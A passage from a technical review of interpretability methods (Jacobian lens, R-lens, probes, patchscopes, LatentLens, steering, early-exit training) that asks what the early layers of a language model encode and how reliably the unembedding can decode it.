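$$p_\ell(\alpha) = \frac{\left(h_\ell(\alpha)-h_\ell(0)\right)\cdot\left(h_\ell(1)-h_\ell(0)\right)}{\left\|h_\ell(1)-h_\ell(0)\right\|^2}$$

The value is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In early layers it is roughly proportional to the share of A in the blend, so an input with 40% of country A gives a state about 40% of the way along the line. From about layer 38 it stays near 0 or near 1 and switches abruptly at some threshold value of $\alpha$, because by then the state represents one country instead of a blend.

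This is good evidence that something changes in the model at about the depth where J-lens readouts become legible, but it doesn't show that earlier states are empty. An early state that is 40% of the way between two countries contains information about both, in a form simple enough to measure along a straight line.

In the same experiment, the J-lens readouts from the very first layers rank neither country's name high, even when the input is an ordinary, unblended country. The state starts as that country's embedding, and the country plainly affects what the model can go on to write, so the lens must be failing to decode information that is present. The names of unblended countries appear in the readout a few layers later, still before layer 38, while blended inputs produce a country's name only by about layer 38. The J-lens readout is therefore not blank throughout the first third of the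 layers, but it shows the current word there, which early layers should also represent under the no-prediction view.

### Why an average Jacobian can misrepresent its members

The J-lens may fail in early layers because of the averaging. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average of Jacobians need not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it. A simple case is a direction that later layers turn 90 degrees one way in half of all contexts and 90 degrees the other way in the rest:

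$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The average of two matrices can destroy information in the state even when each matrix preserves all of it. In four open models, Ostrow and colleagues compared individual Jacobians taken halfway through the network with the average Jacobian, and found that the average has a visibly different structure.

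They also worked out which directions survive. For a direction $v$ of length one, the strength of the averaged response is a product of three terms:

$$\|J_\ell v\| = \rho_c(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,a(v)$$

The term $a(v)$ is the average size of the effect that a change along $v$ has on the final states. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ and the context coherence $\rho_c$ both run from 0 to 1. The first is high when the effect points the same way at successive later positions, and the second is high when it points the same way in different texts. A direction with an effect of 10 but coherences of 0.1 and 0.5 gets a strength of 0.5, while one with an effect of 1 and both coherences at 0.9 gets 0.81. The J-lens therefore gives more weight to features that work the same way everywhere, such as the topic of a document, than to those whose role changes with the context or from word to word.

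This may explain why readouts from the first third of the layers are noisy. A change made in an early layer passes through many more layers than one made late, and each layer's effect on it can vary with the context. If the effects of most early directions cancel when averaged, only a few will remain, which would match the small space that the early J-lens vectors occupy. Ostrow and colleagues tested their theory on small artificial prediction tasks, not on Sonnet 4.5's early layers.

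Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, approach the same question through regression. They use a known result, Stein's lemma, which concerns a function $f$ of a hidden state $h$ whose values follow a multivariate bell curve:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[J_f(h)\right] = \text{Cov}\left(f(h),h\right)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The left side is the average Jacobian, and the right side is the slope of the best linear regression. If the two were always equal, the J-lens would have no advantage over a regression. But the lemma assumes that the final state depends on one hidden state alone, and in a transformer it also depends on the states at other positions. In the example with French and Italian texts, the Jacobian is 0.1 and the regression slope is 0.9. This gap would remain even if all the numbers were normally distributed.

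The equation also fails when hidden states don't follow a bell curve, and Ostrow and colleagues object that real ones don't because they contain outlier values. Yan and colleagues allow for this. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, they measured how far the J-lens is from the best linear map, and the error that even the best linear map leaves because the later layers are nonlinear. Both errors grow with distance from the output, and Yan and colleagues give this as the reason the J-lens fails in early layers. If they are right, no single matrix can remove all the noise from early-layer readouts.

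The averaging can be improved. A small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total size of the Jacobians, so Yan and colleagues tried averaging only the largest ones. Using the top 20% raised the number of places where an expected intermediate concept appears among the top ten tokens from 18.7 to 22.1, but using only the top 1% lowered it to 16.5. Using only a state's effect on its own position gave 17.1, and using only its effect on later positions gave 15.0, so neither effect alone accounts for the full result. These counts combine all layers, and Yan and colleagues describe the study as still in progress.

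### The R-lens

A more direct test is to correct the Jacobian and see whether early readouts improve. In *R-lens: Making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026) suspected that errors build up as backpropagation moves from the final layer to the early ones. Their R-lens keeps the J-lens's averaging and decoding but changes the gradients using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for tracing how much each part of a network's input contributed to its output.

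The rules address a mismatch in the J-lens, which multiplies the whole hidden state by a Jacobian, even though a Jacobian describes the effect of a small change. For a nonlinear component, that product can be far from the component's actual output. This mismatch matters for three kinds of component.

Normalization divides a vector by a number proportional to its length, so making the vector slightly longer doesn't change the result. The ordinary gradient along the vector's own direction is therefore zero, and the vector's contribution vanishes. The R-lens restores this contribution by treating the divisor as a fixed number.

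Many MLPs use the function $\text{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is a smooth step from 0 to 1. At $z = -2$, the output is -0.24. The ordinary gradient is -0.09, and multiplying it by the input gives +0.18, which has the wrong sign. The R-lens replaces the gradient with $\sigma(z)$, which is 0.12 here, so the product equals the output exactly.

MLPs of this type also multiply two signals. If the signals are 2 and 3, the output is 6, but adding up each signal times its gradient gives 12. The R-lens halves both gradients to avoid counting the product twice.

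*J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of fitted lenses, describes its J-lens and R-lens as a matched pair, fitted on the same 25 prompts with identical forward passes. Any difference between their readouts must then come from the gradient rules.

Blank and colleagues report several cases in which the R-lens shows a relevant concept much earlier than the J-lens. At "sushi", in a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appears at layer 2 with the R-lens and layer 14 with the J-lens (layer numbers here are counts, not percentages). At "Jordan", in a sentence about Michael Jordan's sport, "basketball" appears at layer 4 instead of layer 20. At the misspelled word "aganst", the R-lens ranks "against" first at layer 4, while the J-lens never shows it at that position. At "Verona", the R-lens ranks "Italy" first around layer 5, while the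 J-lens ranks it below 1,000.

The early readouts also contain far fewer of what Blank and colleagues call "trash tokens", such as "euw", "tav" and "zinho". The current word or its neighbours often appear instead, such as "fifth" after "fourth". Blank and colleagues argue that this shows it is "clearly false" that early layers have nothing to read.

Their evidence rules out a completely empty early state, but in several of the examples the R-lens gives the current word or something closely associated with it. The embedding of "sushi" may already resemble that of "Japan" because the two words often occur together. "Japan" would then be readable at layer 2 before the model had done any work on the question. These results are therefore compatible with the claim that early layers lack a next-token prediction.

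The R-lens might also include some of the later layers' processing in its readout. Its rules are designed to trace the actual outputs of later components back to their inputs. If later MLPs usually turn "sushi" into "Japan" in a fairly linear way, the averaged map could carry out part of that step itself. This is less of a risk than with a tuned lens, because a map averaged over 25 general prompts can capture little about sushi in particular.

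Blank and colleagues tested whether the model uses these directions on 30 two-step questions. They erased the direction for the intermediate word from the hidden states at the second-to-last token and measured the drop in accuracy, sampling each question eight times. On nearly all models, erasing the R-lens direction lowered accuracy much more than erasing the J-lens or logit-lens direction. This still held when they erased directions only in the first half of the layers, except in the two smaller mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. The model therefore relies on these directions. The test can't show whether a direction already means "Japan" or carries information from which later layers derive that meaning. The J-lens also has the most trouble in the first third of the layers, which the first-half test doesn't isolate.

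They also use linear probes to estimate how early a concept could become readable. The R-lens comes closer to that estimate than the J-lens does, and for landmarks it reads the concept even earlier than the estimate. But the probes learned to tell apart ten items of one kind, such as ten famous athletes, which they can do from the name alone. A probe can therefore succeed before the model has retrieved any fact about the athlete, so the estimate may be too early for words such as "basketball".

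On tests like those of Gurnee and colleagues, the R-lens did no better than the J-lens in the smallest ordinary model and the smallest mixture-of-experts model. It did better in all the others, by a margin that grew with size and was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion per token. For some mixture-of-experts models, Blank and colleagues also tuned the R-lens by trying several strengths for a component that is always active. The ordinary J-lens has no such step, so the tuning could account for part of the gap in those models.

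### Tests in which the corrections did not help

The R-lens did not improve on the J-lens in early layers when Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) used both to measure a model's uncertainty in *U-Space*. They score how strongly the hidden state at the marker ending the model's reasoning aligns with words for doubt, such as "unclear" and "dubious", as opposed to words for certainty, and test whether the score predicts a wrong answer. They computed the score at every layer of Qwen3.5-27B with both lenses, fitted on the same data, and the two curves were closely correlated.

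This result is consistent with the cleaner word lists. The score uses only a chosen set of directions, so an unrelated token at the top of the readout doesn't affect it. Doubt about an answer also comes from the whole chain of reasoning, and in the first layers attention has had little chance to bring that information to the end marker, so it may not be there yet. The comparison covers one model and one run of generated answers.

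*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post by a self-described beginner, reports that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens in two small models. The post compared the ranks that the two lenses gave to the model's own top next token. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, its median rank was in the thousands, while the logit lens stayed between 1 and 43. The code passed two sensible checks. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the computed gradients matched the effects of real perturbations.

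The J-lens was expected to do worse than the logit lens at next-token prediction in GPT-2, since it does in Sonnet 4.5 too. But it also gave lower probabilities to the tokens one to five places further on, where averaging over future positions should help. GPT-2 leaves little to correct, because the logit lens already works well on it. The logit lens's good ranks partly reflect a constant that GPT-2's last step adds to both readouts, which favours frequent tokens. Without this constant, the logit lens's median rank at layer 0 goes from 43 to 910, and the J-lens's goes from 2,759 to 40,992, in a vocabulary of about 50,000.

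One of the post's checks supports the theory that the averaging is at fault. Leaving out the first 16 positions of each passage when fitting the J-lens improved its typical early-layer rank from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out 32 improved it to 408. The first few tokens of a text often have extreme hidden states, and here they distorted the average for all the other tokens. The logit lens still did better than the J-lens at every layer.

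### How much of the noise each correction removes

The J-lens removes almost none of the noise in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. It starts to help near layer 38, which means that many of the odd words the logit lens gives between layers 38 and 58 are misreadings of states with relevant content. The tuned lens gives more sensible early predictions, but in the first third nearly all of its gain over the logit lens comes from its constant term, and it is unclear how much its readouts there depend on the text.

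The R-lens removes the most early noise without training on the output, at least in larger open models. Blank and colleagues present their overall results as charts with few exact figures, and nobody has yet published a comparison on Sonnet 4.5. The examples from Blank and colleagues, and the country names that the J-lens shows before layer 38, make it unlikely that early states are empty. Misreading therefore explains a good part of the early gibberish. Corrected readouts mostly show the current word and related ideas, and have so far shown little sign of the next token in the first few layers.

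## What other methods find in layers the unembedding cannot read

The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens all end with the model's own unembedding, so they describe every hidden state in terms of output tokens. Other methods avoid this by training a separate decoder for one question, or by comparing a hidden state with others whose meaning is known. These methods find a good deal of information in early layers, including in some states where the logit lens gives only noise. Finding information doesn't show that the model uses it, so testing for use requires an experiment that changes the hidden state.

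### Linear probes

A linear probe multiplies a hidden state by a small matrix of learned weights:

$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}\left(W_p h_\ell + b_p\right)$$

The matrix $W_p$ has one row for each possible answer, such as "true" and "false". The researcher leaves the language model unchanged and collects hidden states from texts with known answers. They fit $W_p$ and $b_p$ to some of these states and measure accuracy on the rest. The logit lens has nearly the same form, but it replaces $W_p$ with $W_U$, which is not fitted to the layer or the question.

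In the earlier toy case where the unembedding gives Paris and Rome the same score, the second coordinate of the state still differs between a text about France and one about Italy. A probe that uses this coordinate can therefore always tell the texts apart, whether the coordinate represents the capital, the country or a word that happens to be common in texts about France.

Probes and similar tests often find the most usable information in the middle of a network. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) used each layer's hidden states as summaries of a text in 32 tasks, including classification and clustering. In nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near mid-depth. The last layer is therefore a poor standard for how much information a state contains, but these results don't favour the earliest layers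 either.

### Counts that the unembedding cannot decode

Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, asked language models how many cats a short passage mentions. The passages contained 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 12 cats, along with distractors such as dogs. Most of the tests used Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. The probe was a linear regression that predicts the count as a number, so its score is

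$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (n_i - \hat{n}_i)^2}{\sum_i (n_i - \bar{n})^2}$$

where $n_i$ is the true count, $\hat{n}_i$ the probe's estimate and $\bar{n}$ the average count. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always gives the average scores 0. Garcia's probe scored 0.977 at layer 0 and peaked at 0.997 at layer 3. With these six counts, the typical error is about 0.6 of a cat at layer 0 and 0.2 at layer 3.

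For these scores, Garcia averaged the hidden states at every mention of a cat, so part of the count may come from the averaging. Suppose the state at each mention records only how many cats have appeared so far. These running totals average 3 with five cats and 4.5 with eight. A linear probe can recover the full count from that average, even though only the state at the last mention records it.

The last token of the prompt is a fairer test, because the model produces its answer there. In a version with counts from 1 to 9, a regression probe on the last token at layer 2 gave the right count 96% of the time after rounding. But Garcia also reports that a classifier on layer 2 states reached only 47.8%. The two results are hard to reconcile, though some of the difference may arise because a regression can use the order of the counts, while a classifier treats them as unrelated labels.

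The logit lens did much worse. Garcia looked only at number tokens and checked whether the right one ranked first. On the averaged states, the lens's accuracy peaked at 23.4%, at layer 21. On the last token, it peaked at 41.6%, at layer 26, slightly above the 38.6% of the model's final output. Always giving the same number would score about 17%. The lens is at a disadvantage on a sixth of the prompts because their answer is 12, which takes two tokens in this model.

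The unembedding decodes counts poorly even at the last layer, so drift between early and late layers can't fully explain the low lens scores. In one check, a classifier trained on last-layer states identified the digit every time, while the model's own unembedding ranked the right digit first in 10% of cases. Garcia also fitted an affine map from each layer to the final state, much as a tuned lens does, and decoded the result, but accuracy stayed at chance in every layer. Even an accurate map to the final state can't help when the unembedding fails to decode the count there.

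Garcia attributes this to the probe's direction being almost at right angles to the unembedding rows for numbers. The average cosine is 0.016, compared with 0.013 for random directions. Other ways of finding the count direction in the last layers gave cosines of up to 0.040, about three times the random value, so some alignment may exist there. A direction for the token the model is about to output reached 0.115.

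When the answer takes several steps to work out, the probes fail as well. On single-digit problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, $R^2$ was close to zero, so the model doesn't hold the answers in a simple linear form at the end of the question. This is what we would expect on the no-prediction view, and it suggests that the early count in the cat passages depends on how directly the text gives it.

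### Letters inside words

A model can also encode details of its input that never appear in a readout. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and most models did little better than guessing.

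Linear probes did much better, recovering the number of times a letter occurs with over 80% accuracy at most layers when applied to the last token of the word. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes on single tokens scored above 90% in the first layers. The probes were tested on words and tokens they had not been trained on, so they had not simply memorized spellings. Rare letters inflate the averages somewhat, because few words contain a letter such as "q" twice and the probe then mostly has to choose between 0 and 1.

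Token position matters as much as depth. At the last token of the prompt, where Qwen2.5-3B predicts its answer, probe accuracy stayed below 80% at every layer. The model encodes the letters at the word's position, and some of that information doesn't reach the last token. An early readout there could therefore lack the count even with a perfect decoder.

Datta and colleagues also used the logit lens to argue that the last layers suppress the right answer. They subtracted the probability of the correct answer from that of the model's eventual answer, and found that this gap widened in the last two layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer raised the probability of the model's habitual answer, "1", by about 30 percentage points. But they measured the gap only on prompts that the model got wrong, where it must be positive at the final layer. A growing preference for "1" would widen the gap even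 if the probability of the correct answer did not fall.

### False premises in questions about video

In some models, the logit lens appears to show almost nothing at any depth. Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied models that take video, sound and text together in *Senses Wide Shut*. They wrote questions about 500 film clips and then changed one detail, for example by calling a maroon shirt blue. The models could choose the answer that a detail in the question was wrong, but most rarely did. OmniVinci answered 75.4% of the unaltered visual questions correctly and rejected only 6.6% of the altered ones.

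Nguyen and colleagues trained linear probes to tell altered questions from unaltered ones, and recorded the logit-lens probability of the correct option. In OmniVinci, MiniCPM-o 2.6 and Baichuan-Omni-1.5, that probability was near zero at every layer, but the probes identified altered visual questions with 83% to 99% accuracy. They concluded that the unembedding cannot decode the signal in these three models.

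The contrast between the probe and the logit lens is weaker than it looks. At the last layer, the lens reproduces the model's own output, so a model that picks the right option three times out of four should usually give that option a high probability. But the lens's average probability for the correct option in OmniVinci never exceeds 0.7%, even on unaltered questions. Perhaps the model starts its answers with a token other than the option letter, or the measurement differed from the model's own last step. Either would produce low values without any misalignment in the hidden states. The methods also measure different things, since the probe detects a false premise and the lens measures the probability of the correct option.

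For comparison with the probe scores, always answering "unaltered" would score 67%, because two thirds of the examples were unaltered, and a classifier that used only the words of the question reached 73%. The 99% comes from Baichuan-Omni-1.5, which Nguyen and colleagues leave out of some comparisons. The other two models scored about 84%, and about 79% after the researchers removed what the question's wording could predict. For sound, the corresponding scores often fell below the text-only classifier's. The evidence for extra visual information is therefore fairly good, but it comes from each model's best layer and is weak evidence about early layers in general.

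### The probe gap

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* measures directly how much a trained decoder adds to the logit lens. It defines the probe gap at layer $\ell$ as

$$\Delta(\ell) = A_{\text{MLP}}(\ell) - A_{\text{lens}}(\ell)$$

Here $A_{\text{lens}}$ is the share of prompts for which the logit lens ranks the right answer first. $A_{\text{MLP}}$ is the same share after a small neural network has corrected the hidden state. The network has two layers, so it can make nonlinear corrections that a linear probe or a tuned lens can't.

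In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the logit lens scored zero on all five kinds of prompt from layer 0 to layer 15. The table gives the first layer where the corrected readout was right on more than half the prompts, and the first layer where the logit lens was right on more than a tenth.

| Kind of prompt | Example | Corrected readout | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," | Layer 1 | Layer 19 |
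| Geography | "Paris is the capital of" | Layer 7 | Layer 22 |
| Arithmetic | "2 + 5 =" | Layer 11 | Layer 21 |
| Word change | "The opposite of hot is" | Layer 19 | Layer 18 |
| Analogy | "hot is to cold as big is to" | Layer 20 | Layer 17 |

For opposites and analogies, a trained decoder does almost no better than the logit lens in the early layers. The answer seems to become available only when the logit lens starts to show it, which supports the view that early layers do not yet hold a prediction for these prompts.

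The large gaps in the other rows may come partly from the correction itself. It can learn that Thursday follows Wednesday, and then produce "Thursday" from an early state that encodes only "Wednesday". On geography, the corrected readout was right every time at its best layer, although the model answers only 60.1% of those prompts correctly, so the correction must supply some answers that the model doesn't give. $A_{\text{MLP}}$ also averages over all the prompts, including the 80% used to train the correction, so memorized answers may raise the score.

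The paper interprets a large gap as a sign that the state encodes the answer nonlinearly. But $A_{\text{lens}}$ tests only one linear decoder, the model's unembedding, and another might do better. Tuned lenses, which are also linear apart from the final normalization, made the answers appear two to five layers earlier, so at least part of the gap comes from misalignment between the state and the unembedding.

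### Recalling a fact about a name

In factual prompts, information can be present in early layers but missing from the position being read. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model predicts the next word, which should be "basketball", from the hidden state at "of", but information about Jordan first appears at his name.

In 2022, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find the components that factual answers depend on. In 2023, Geva and colleagues described recall as a two-step process. First, the MLPs in lower layers add facts about the subject to the hidden states at its name. For Jordan, these might include his sport and his nationality. Then, at the last position, attention in upper layers picks out the fact needed to complete the prompt. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) summarize and test this account in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation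 of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*.

On this account, an early readout at "of" can't show "basketball", because the information it comes from is still at another position. An early readout at "Jordan" might show it, as the R-lens does from layer 4, but "basketball" would be wrong as a prediction of the next word there, since the text continues with "plays".

Yu and colleagues looked for the first step in Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J models of 6 to 7 billion parameters. They applied the logit lens to the MLP outputs at the last token of the subject's name, instead of the whole hidden state. For most questions that a model answered correctly, the answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer. In Llama-2, the top 1% is 320 tokens, so someone who looked only at the top few would usually miss the answer. The test is also lenient because it takes the best of 32 layers.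 If rankings were random and independent across layers, a token would reach the top 1% at least once about 27% of the time.

They used the same threshold to sort wrong answers. In Llama-2, the correct answer had reached the top 1% at the name in 77.9% of the errors, so those errors probably arose in the later selection. In GPT-J the share was 32.7%, and more of the errors seemed to begin with a failure to retrieve the fact.

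Their causal test works without applying the unembedding to intermediate layers. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name and kept the cases where the noise happened to move a wrong answer towards the right one. They then swapped the outputs of single components between the noisy and ordinary runs. Lower-layer MLPs at the name had the most influence when retrieval had failed, and upper-layer attention did when selection had failed. This fits the two-step account, although noise that happens to favour the right answer may not restore the normal process of recall.

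### Patchscopes and LatentLens

The model's own later layers can also decode a hidden state. Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) copies the state into a second prompt and lets the model continue from there. Researchers choose the second prompt to get the information they want, for example by asking the model to repeat or describe whatever the inserted state represents.

Kaplan and colleagues' repetition test on split words works this way. It can recover words that have no single token, which the logit lens can't do even in principle. But the later layers process the inserted state before the model outputs a word, so the answer may include information that those layers added. If the second prompt asks which country a dish comes from, a state that holds only "sushi" could produce "Japan".

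LatentLens interprets a hidden state by comparing it with stored ones, without using later layers or training anything. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, ran a language model on about three million image captions and stored hidden states for their words from eight layers. The captions containing the stored states with the highest cosine similarity to a new state serve as its description, with the matching word marked. For example, a state might match "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks", which gives more detail than a single token could.

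Krojer and colleagues tested LatentLens on models that turn parts of an image into vectors and feed them to a language model alongside the text. GPT-5 judged whether any of the top five words fitted the relevant part of the image, and its judgments agreed substantially with human ones. In the nine models they assembled, the logit lens gave fitting words for less than 25% of the image vectors in early layers, while LatentLens did so for roughly 60% to 85% in almost all models and layers. A tuned lens did no better than the logit lens.

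One example used an image that contained written words. At an image vector where LatentLens gave "couch", the logit lens gave "potato", which is a reasonable next word after "couch" but would count against it on a test that asks what the image shows. Predicting the next word in this way may also explain some of the logit lens's low score elsewhere.

Using captions also helps LatentLens, because words from image captions are more likely to fit an image than fragments from a whole vocabulary. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that the captions may affect the judgments. Results also varied between existing models. LatentLens averaged 86% across layers for Molmo-7B-D and about 33% to 35% for two larger models, although it still had the highest average of the methods compared in each model.

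These results may not carry over to ordinary text. Image vectors at the start of the language model matched the stored text states from middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, better than those from the first layers. A separate vision network has already processed the image, so an image vector in layer 1 has been through more processing than a word vector in layer 1. The high scores show that the final unembedding can miss content that comparison with other hidden states reveals, but they don't measure how much content an early text state has.

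### Information that a model holds and information that it uses

The standard objection to probes is that they can decode information that has no effect on the output. In the toy case with France and Italy, suppose the later layers ignore the second coordinate and take the country from another token position. The probe would still be right every time, but erasing that coordinate would not change the model's answer.

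Some interventions change the output without answering this objection. Garcia used a layer 2 probe to estimate the count, then added 100 to the logit of the matching digit, which raised accuracy from 13.7% to 98.7%. This confirms that the probe is accurate, but the researcher, not the model, added the count to the output. In an earlier version of the test, supplying the true count in the same way gave 100% accuracy.

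Nguyen and colleagues did something similar with their signal for false premises, raising the logits of the rejection options when a probe detected an altered question. The average of the accuracies on altered and unaltered questions rose by 15 percentage points across eight models. They describe the signal as actionable, but the experiment shows only that an outside system can act on it, not that the models do so themselves.

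Steering is a more direct test because it changes the hidden state and lets the model compute its output from there. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* computed the average difference between states for prompts with a chosen answer and states for other prompts, then added that difference to new states. A trained linear classifier scored over 93% at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering in early layers had no effect. In a demonstration with London and Paris, steering at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", while steering at layer 13 did nothing.

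The 93% may be less impressive than it sounds. If the classifier's task was to separate prompts with the chosen answer from the rest, always guessing "the rest" would have scored between 88% and 99%, depending on the kind of prompt. Early steering could also have failed even if the model uses early information, because the average difference can include features that merely accompany the answer, and later attention may bring back the original information from positions that the steering didn't change.

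Activation patching can cover those positions. Datta and colleagues copied states from a prompt about "apple" into one about "ada" and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the right count for "apple". Information from the word and the letter reached later positions from the middle layers onward. No single attention layer carried much of it, with individual effects mostly below 5%. The letter information has some causal support, but the effect is weak and spread out, and it doesn't show that the model computes a count in its first layers.

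The strongest causal evidence from early layers concerns information that identifies the input. Kaplan and colleagues removed the updates that carry a country's whole name, and Fan and colleagues copied early states at the audio positions. Both interventions changed the models' answers. Yu and colleagues exchanged lower MLP outputs and found further evidence that facts retrieved at a name affect the answer. The early count in Qwen3-8B has no comparable causal support, because Garcia's interventions write to the output or retrain the model's weights. To test whether later layers use the count, one could erase its direction from layer 2 states at every position and measure how the model's own answers change.

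## How training affects early-layer readability

Almost all the models discussed so far were trained with a loss computed only from the last layer's output. If the loss also included earlier layers' outputs, those layers might produce sensible words through the same unembedding. Several groups have trained models this way, mostly to make them faster, and their results help show whether early layers have to be unreadable.

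### What the ordinary loss leaves free

Standard training compares the model's final probabilities with the token that actually comes next. Let $\delta$ be the predicted probabilities minus 1 for the actual token, and let $h_L$ be the last hidden state. Leaving out the final normalization, the gradients for the unembedding and for an earlier state are

$$\nabla_{W_U} = \delta\,h_L^{\top}, \qquad \nabla_{h_\ell} = \left(\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell}\right)^{\top} W_U^{\top}\,\delta$$

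The loss gradient for the unembedding contains only the last layer's state, so the unembedding adapts only to last-layer states. The gradient for an early state passes through every later layer, so training adjusts that state according to what those layers turn it into. Neither gradient includes the logit lens's scores, $W_U h_\ell$, for the early layer. If one layer swaps two coordinates and a later layer swaps them back, the readouts in between change, but the final output and the loss stay the same.

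Training puts some indirect pressure on early layers to use the same coordinates as later ones, because each layer adds its update to a running sum, and an early update that already favours the right token leaves less for later layers to do.

In practice this pressure seems too weak to keep the middle of a network readable. In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained a 24-layer Llama-style model from scratch on about 26, 52 and 105 billion tokens. With more text, the last layer's perplexity on code fell, but the perplexity of layer 12, decoded with the same unembedding, rose sharply. They note that the layers' states are close to each other early in training and diverge later.

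Released models show a similar difference. On Wikipedia text, the direct readout at layer 16 of 32 has a perplexity of 1,900 in Llama2 7B and 110,000 in Llama3 8B, which Meta trained on much more text. Llama3's larger vocabulary accounts for some of the gap. Assigning every token in that vocabulary the same probability would give a perplexity of about 128,000, but Llama3's readout reaches 269,000 on books and 295,000 on code. A good decoder would do no worse than equal probabilities even if the layer held no information about the next token, so the unembedding must be favouring the wrong tokens, as it does in GPT-Neo-2.7B.

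### Tied and untied embeddings

In OLMo-1B, the first states suit the unembedding less well when the embeddings are tied, even though the input vectors are then also the rows of the unembedding. Lopardo and colleagues report that the tuned lens's divergence at the input layer was 9.2 bits in the tied version, against 7.0 in the untied one. The gap narrows gradually over the following layers.

The state at the input layer is just the current token's embedding, which identifies the token equally well in both models. The extra 2.2 bits therefore reflect how easily the lens can turn the embedding into a prediction, rather than missing information.

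The likely reason is that input and output need different arrangements of the same words. For example, "a" and "an" tend to follow the same words, which favors similar output vectors, but different words come after them, which favors distinct input vectors. When one matrix is used for both, output influences it more. In the first 1,000 steps of a tied run, about 70% of the gradient reaching the shared matrix came from the output side. After the best linear alignment, the final tied matrix had an average cosine of 0.719 with the untied model's output matrix and 0.525 with its input matrix. The first layers of a tied model therefore start from vectors arranged mainly for output.

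To test this explanation, Lopardo and colleagues multiplied the input-side gradients by five in a new run. After 20 billion tokens, the shared matrix's similarity to the untied input matrix had risen from 0.216 to 0.222, and its similarity to the output matrix had fallen from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are in the predicted direction but small, and these similarities don't measure how readable the early layers are.

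The OLMo comparison rests on one training run of each kind, and the runs used different versions of the training data. Two other pairs of models differ in the same direction, by much more. The tuned lens starts at about 17 bits in the tied GPT-Neo-2.7B and 7 in the untied Pythia-2.8B, and at about 25 bits in the tied Qwen3-4B and 12 in the larger, untied Qwen3-8B. The figures for the tied models may be inflated because their lenses had not trained for long enough. Both are worse than a completely flat distribution, which could differ from GPT-Neo's output by at most about 15.6 bits and from Qwen3's by about 17. Slow training of the lens could also account for part of the gap in OLMo.

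Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, calls the input matrix a "reading code" and the output matrix a "writing code", and measures how they change when a model learns them separately. Six untied Pythia models scored between 0.23 and 0.35 for similarity between the two matrices, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. In Pythia-160m, similarity, measured by centered kernel alignment, rose from 0.015 to 0.494 by step 4,000, then fell to 0.210 by the end of training. The output matrix moved about 3.2 times as far from its starting point as the input matrix did. The ratio was about three for both rare and common tokens, so frequent words alone don't explain the difference. This supports the claim that a matrix changes more when it is trained for output, although the study did not decode any hidden states.

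### Training every layer to predict

Elhoushi and colleagues changed training in two ways so that their models could exit early. One is layer dropout, which skips layers at random so that the model relies less on the last ones. In their training of existing models, the chance of skipping layer $\ell$ of $L$, counting from zero, is

$$p_\ell = p_{\max}\left(2^{\ell/(L-1)} - 1\right)$$

The first layer always runs. For Llama2 7B, training skipped the last layer 10% of the time ($p_{\max}$) and a middle layer about 4% of the time.

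The other change is an exit loss, which scores the predictions of intermediate layers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\ell w_\ell\,\text{CE}\left(W_U\,\text{Norm}_f(h_\ell),\,y\right)$$

Here $y$ is the actual next token and CE is the cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability that a layer gives $y$. All layers share the model's own final normalization and unembedding, so this loss directly trains the logit lens's output. The weights $w_\ell$ grow with depth. In Llama2 7B, layer 16 has about a fifth of the last layer's weight. Scoring every layer at every step made the last layer less accurate, so the researchers scored a rotating subset.

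They applied this recipe to released models, training Llama2 7B on 52 billion more tokens and Llama3 8B on 419 billion more. The table compares the middle and last layers on Wikipedia text, on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, and on TriviaQA, where the model must write out a fact.

| Model and test | Layer 16 before | Layer 16 after | Last layer before | Last layer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 7B, perplexity | 1,900 | 8.12 | 4.32 | 4.30 |
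| Llama2 7B, MMLU | 38.9% | 40.2% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Llama2 7B, TriviaQA | 0.6% | 11.8% | 58.5% | 56.8% |
| Llama3 8B, perplexity | 110,000 | 12.2 | 5.63 | 5.38 |
| Llama3 8B, MMLU | 27.6% | 38.1% | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| Llama3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.0% | 14.8% | 65.5% | 62.5% |

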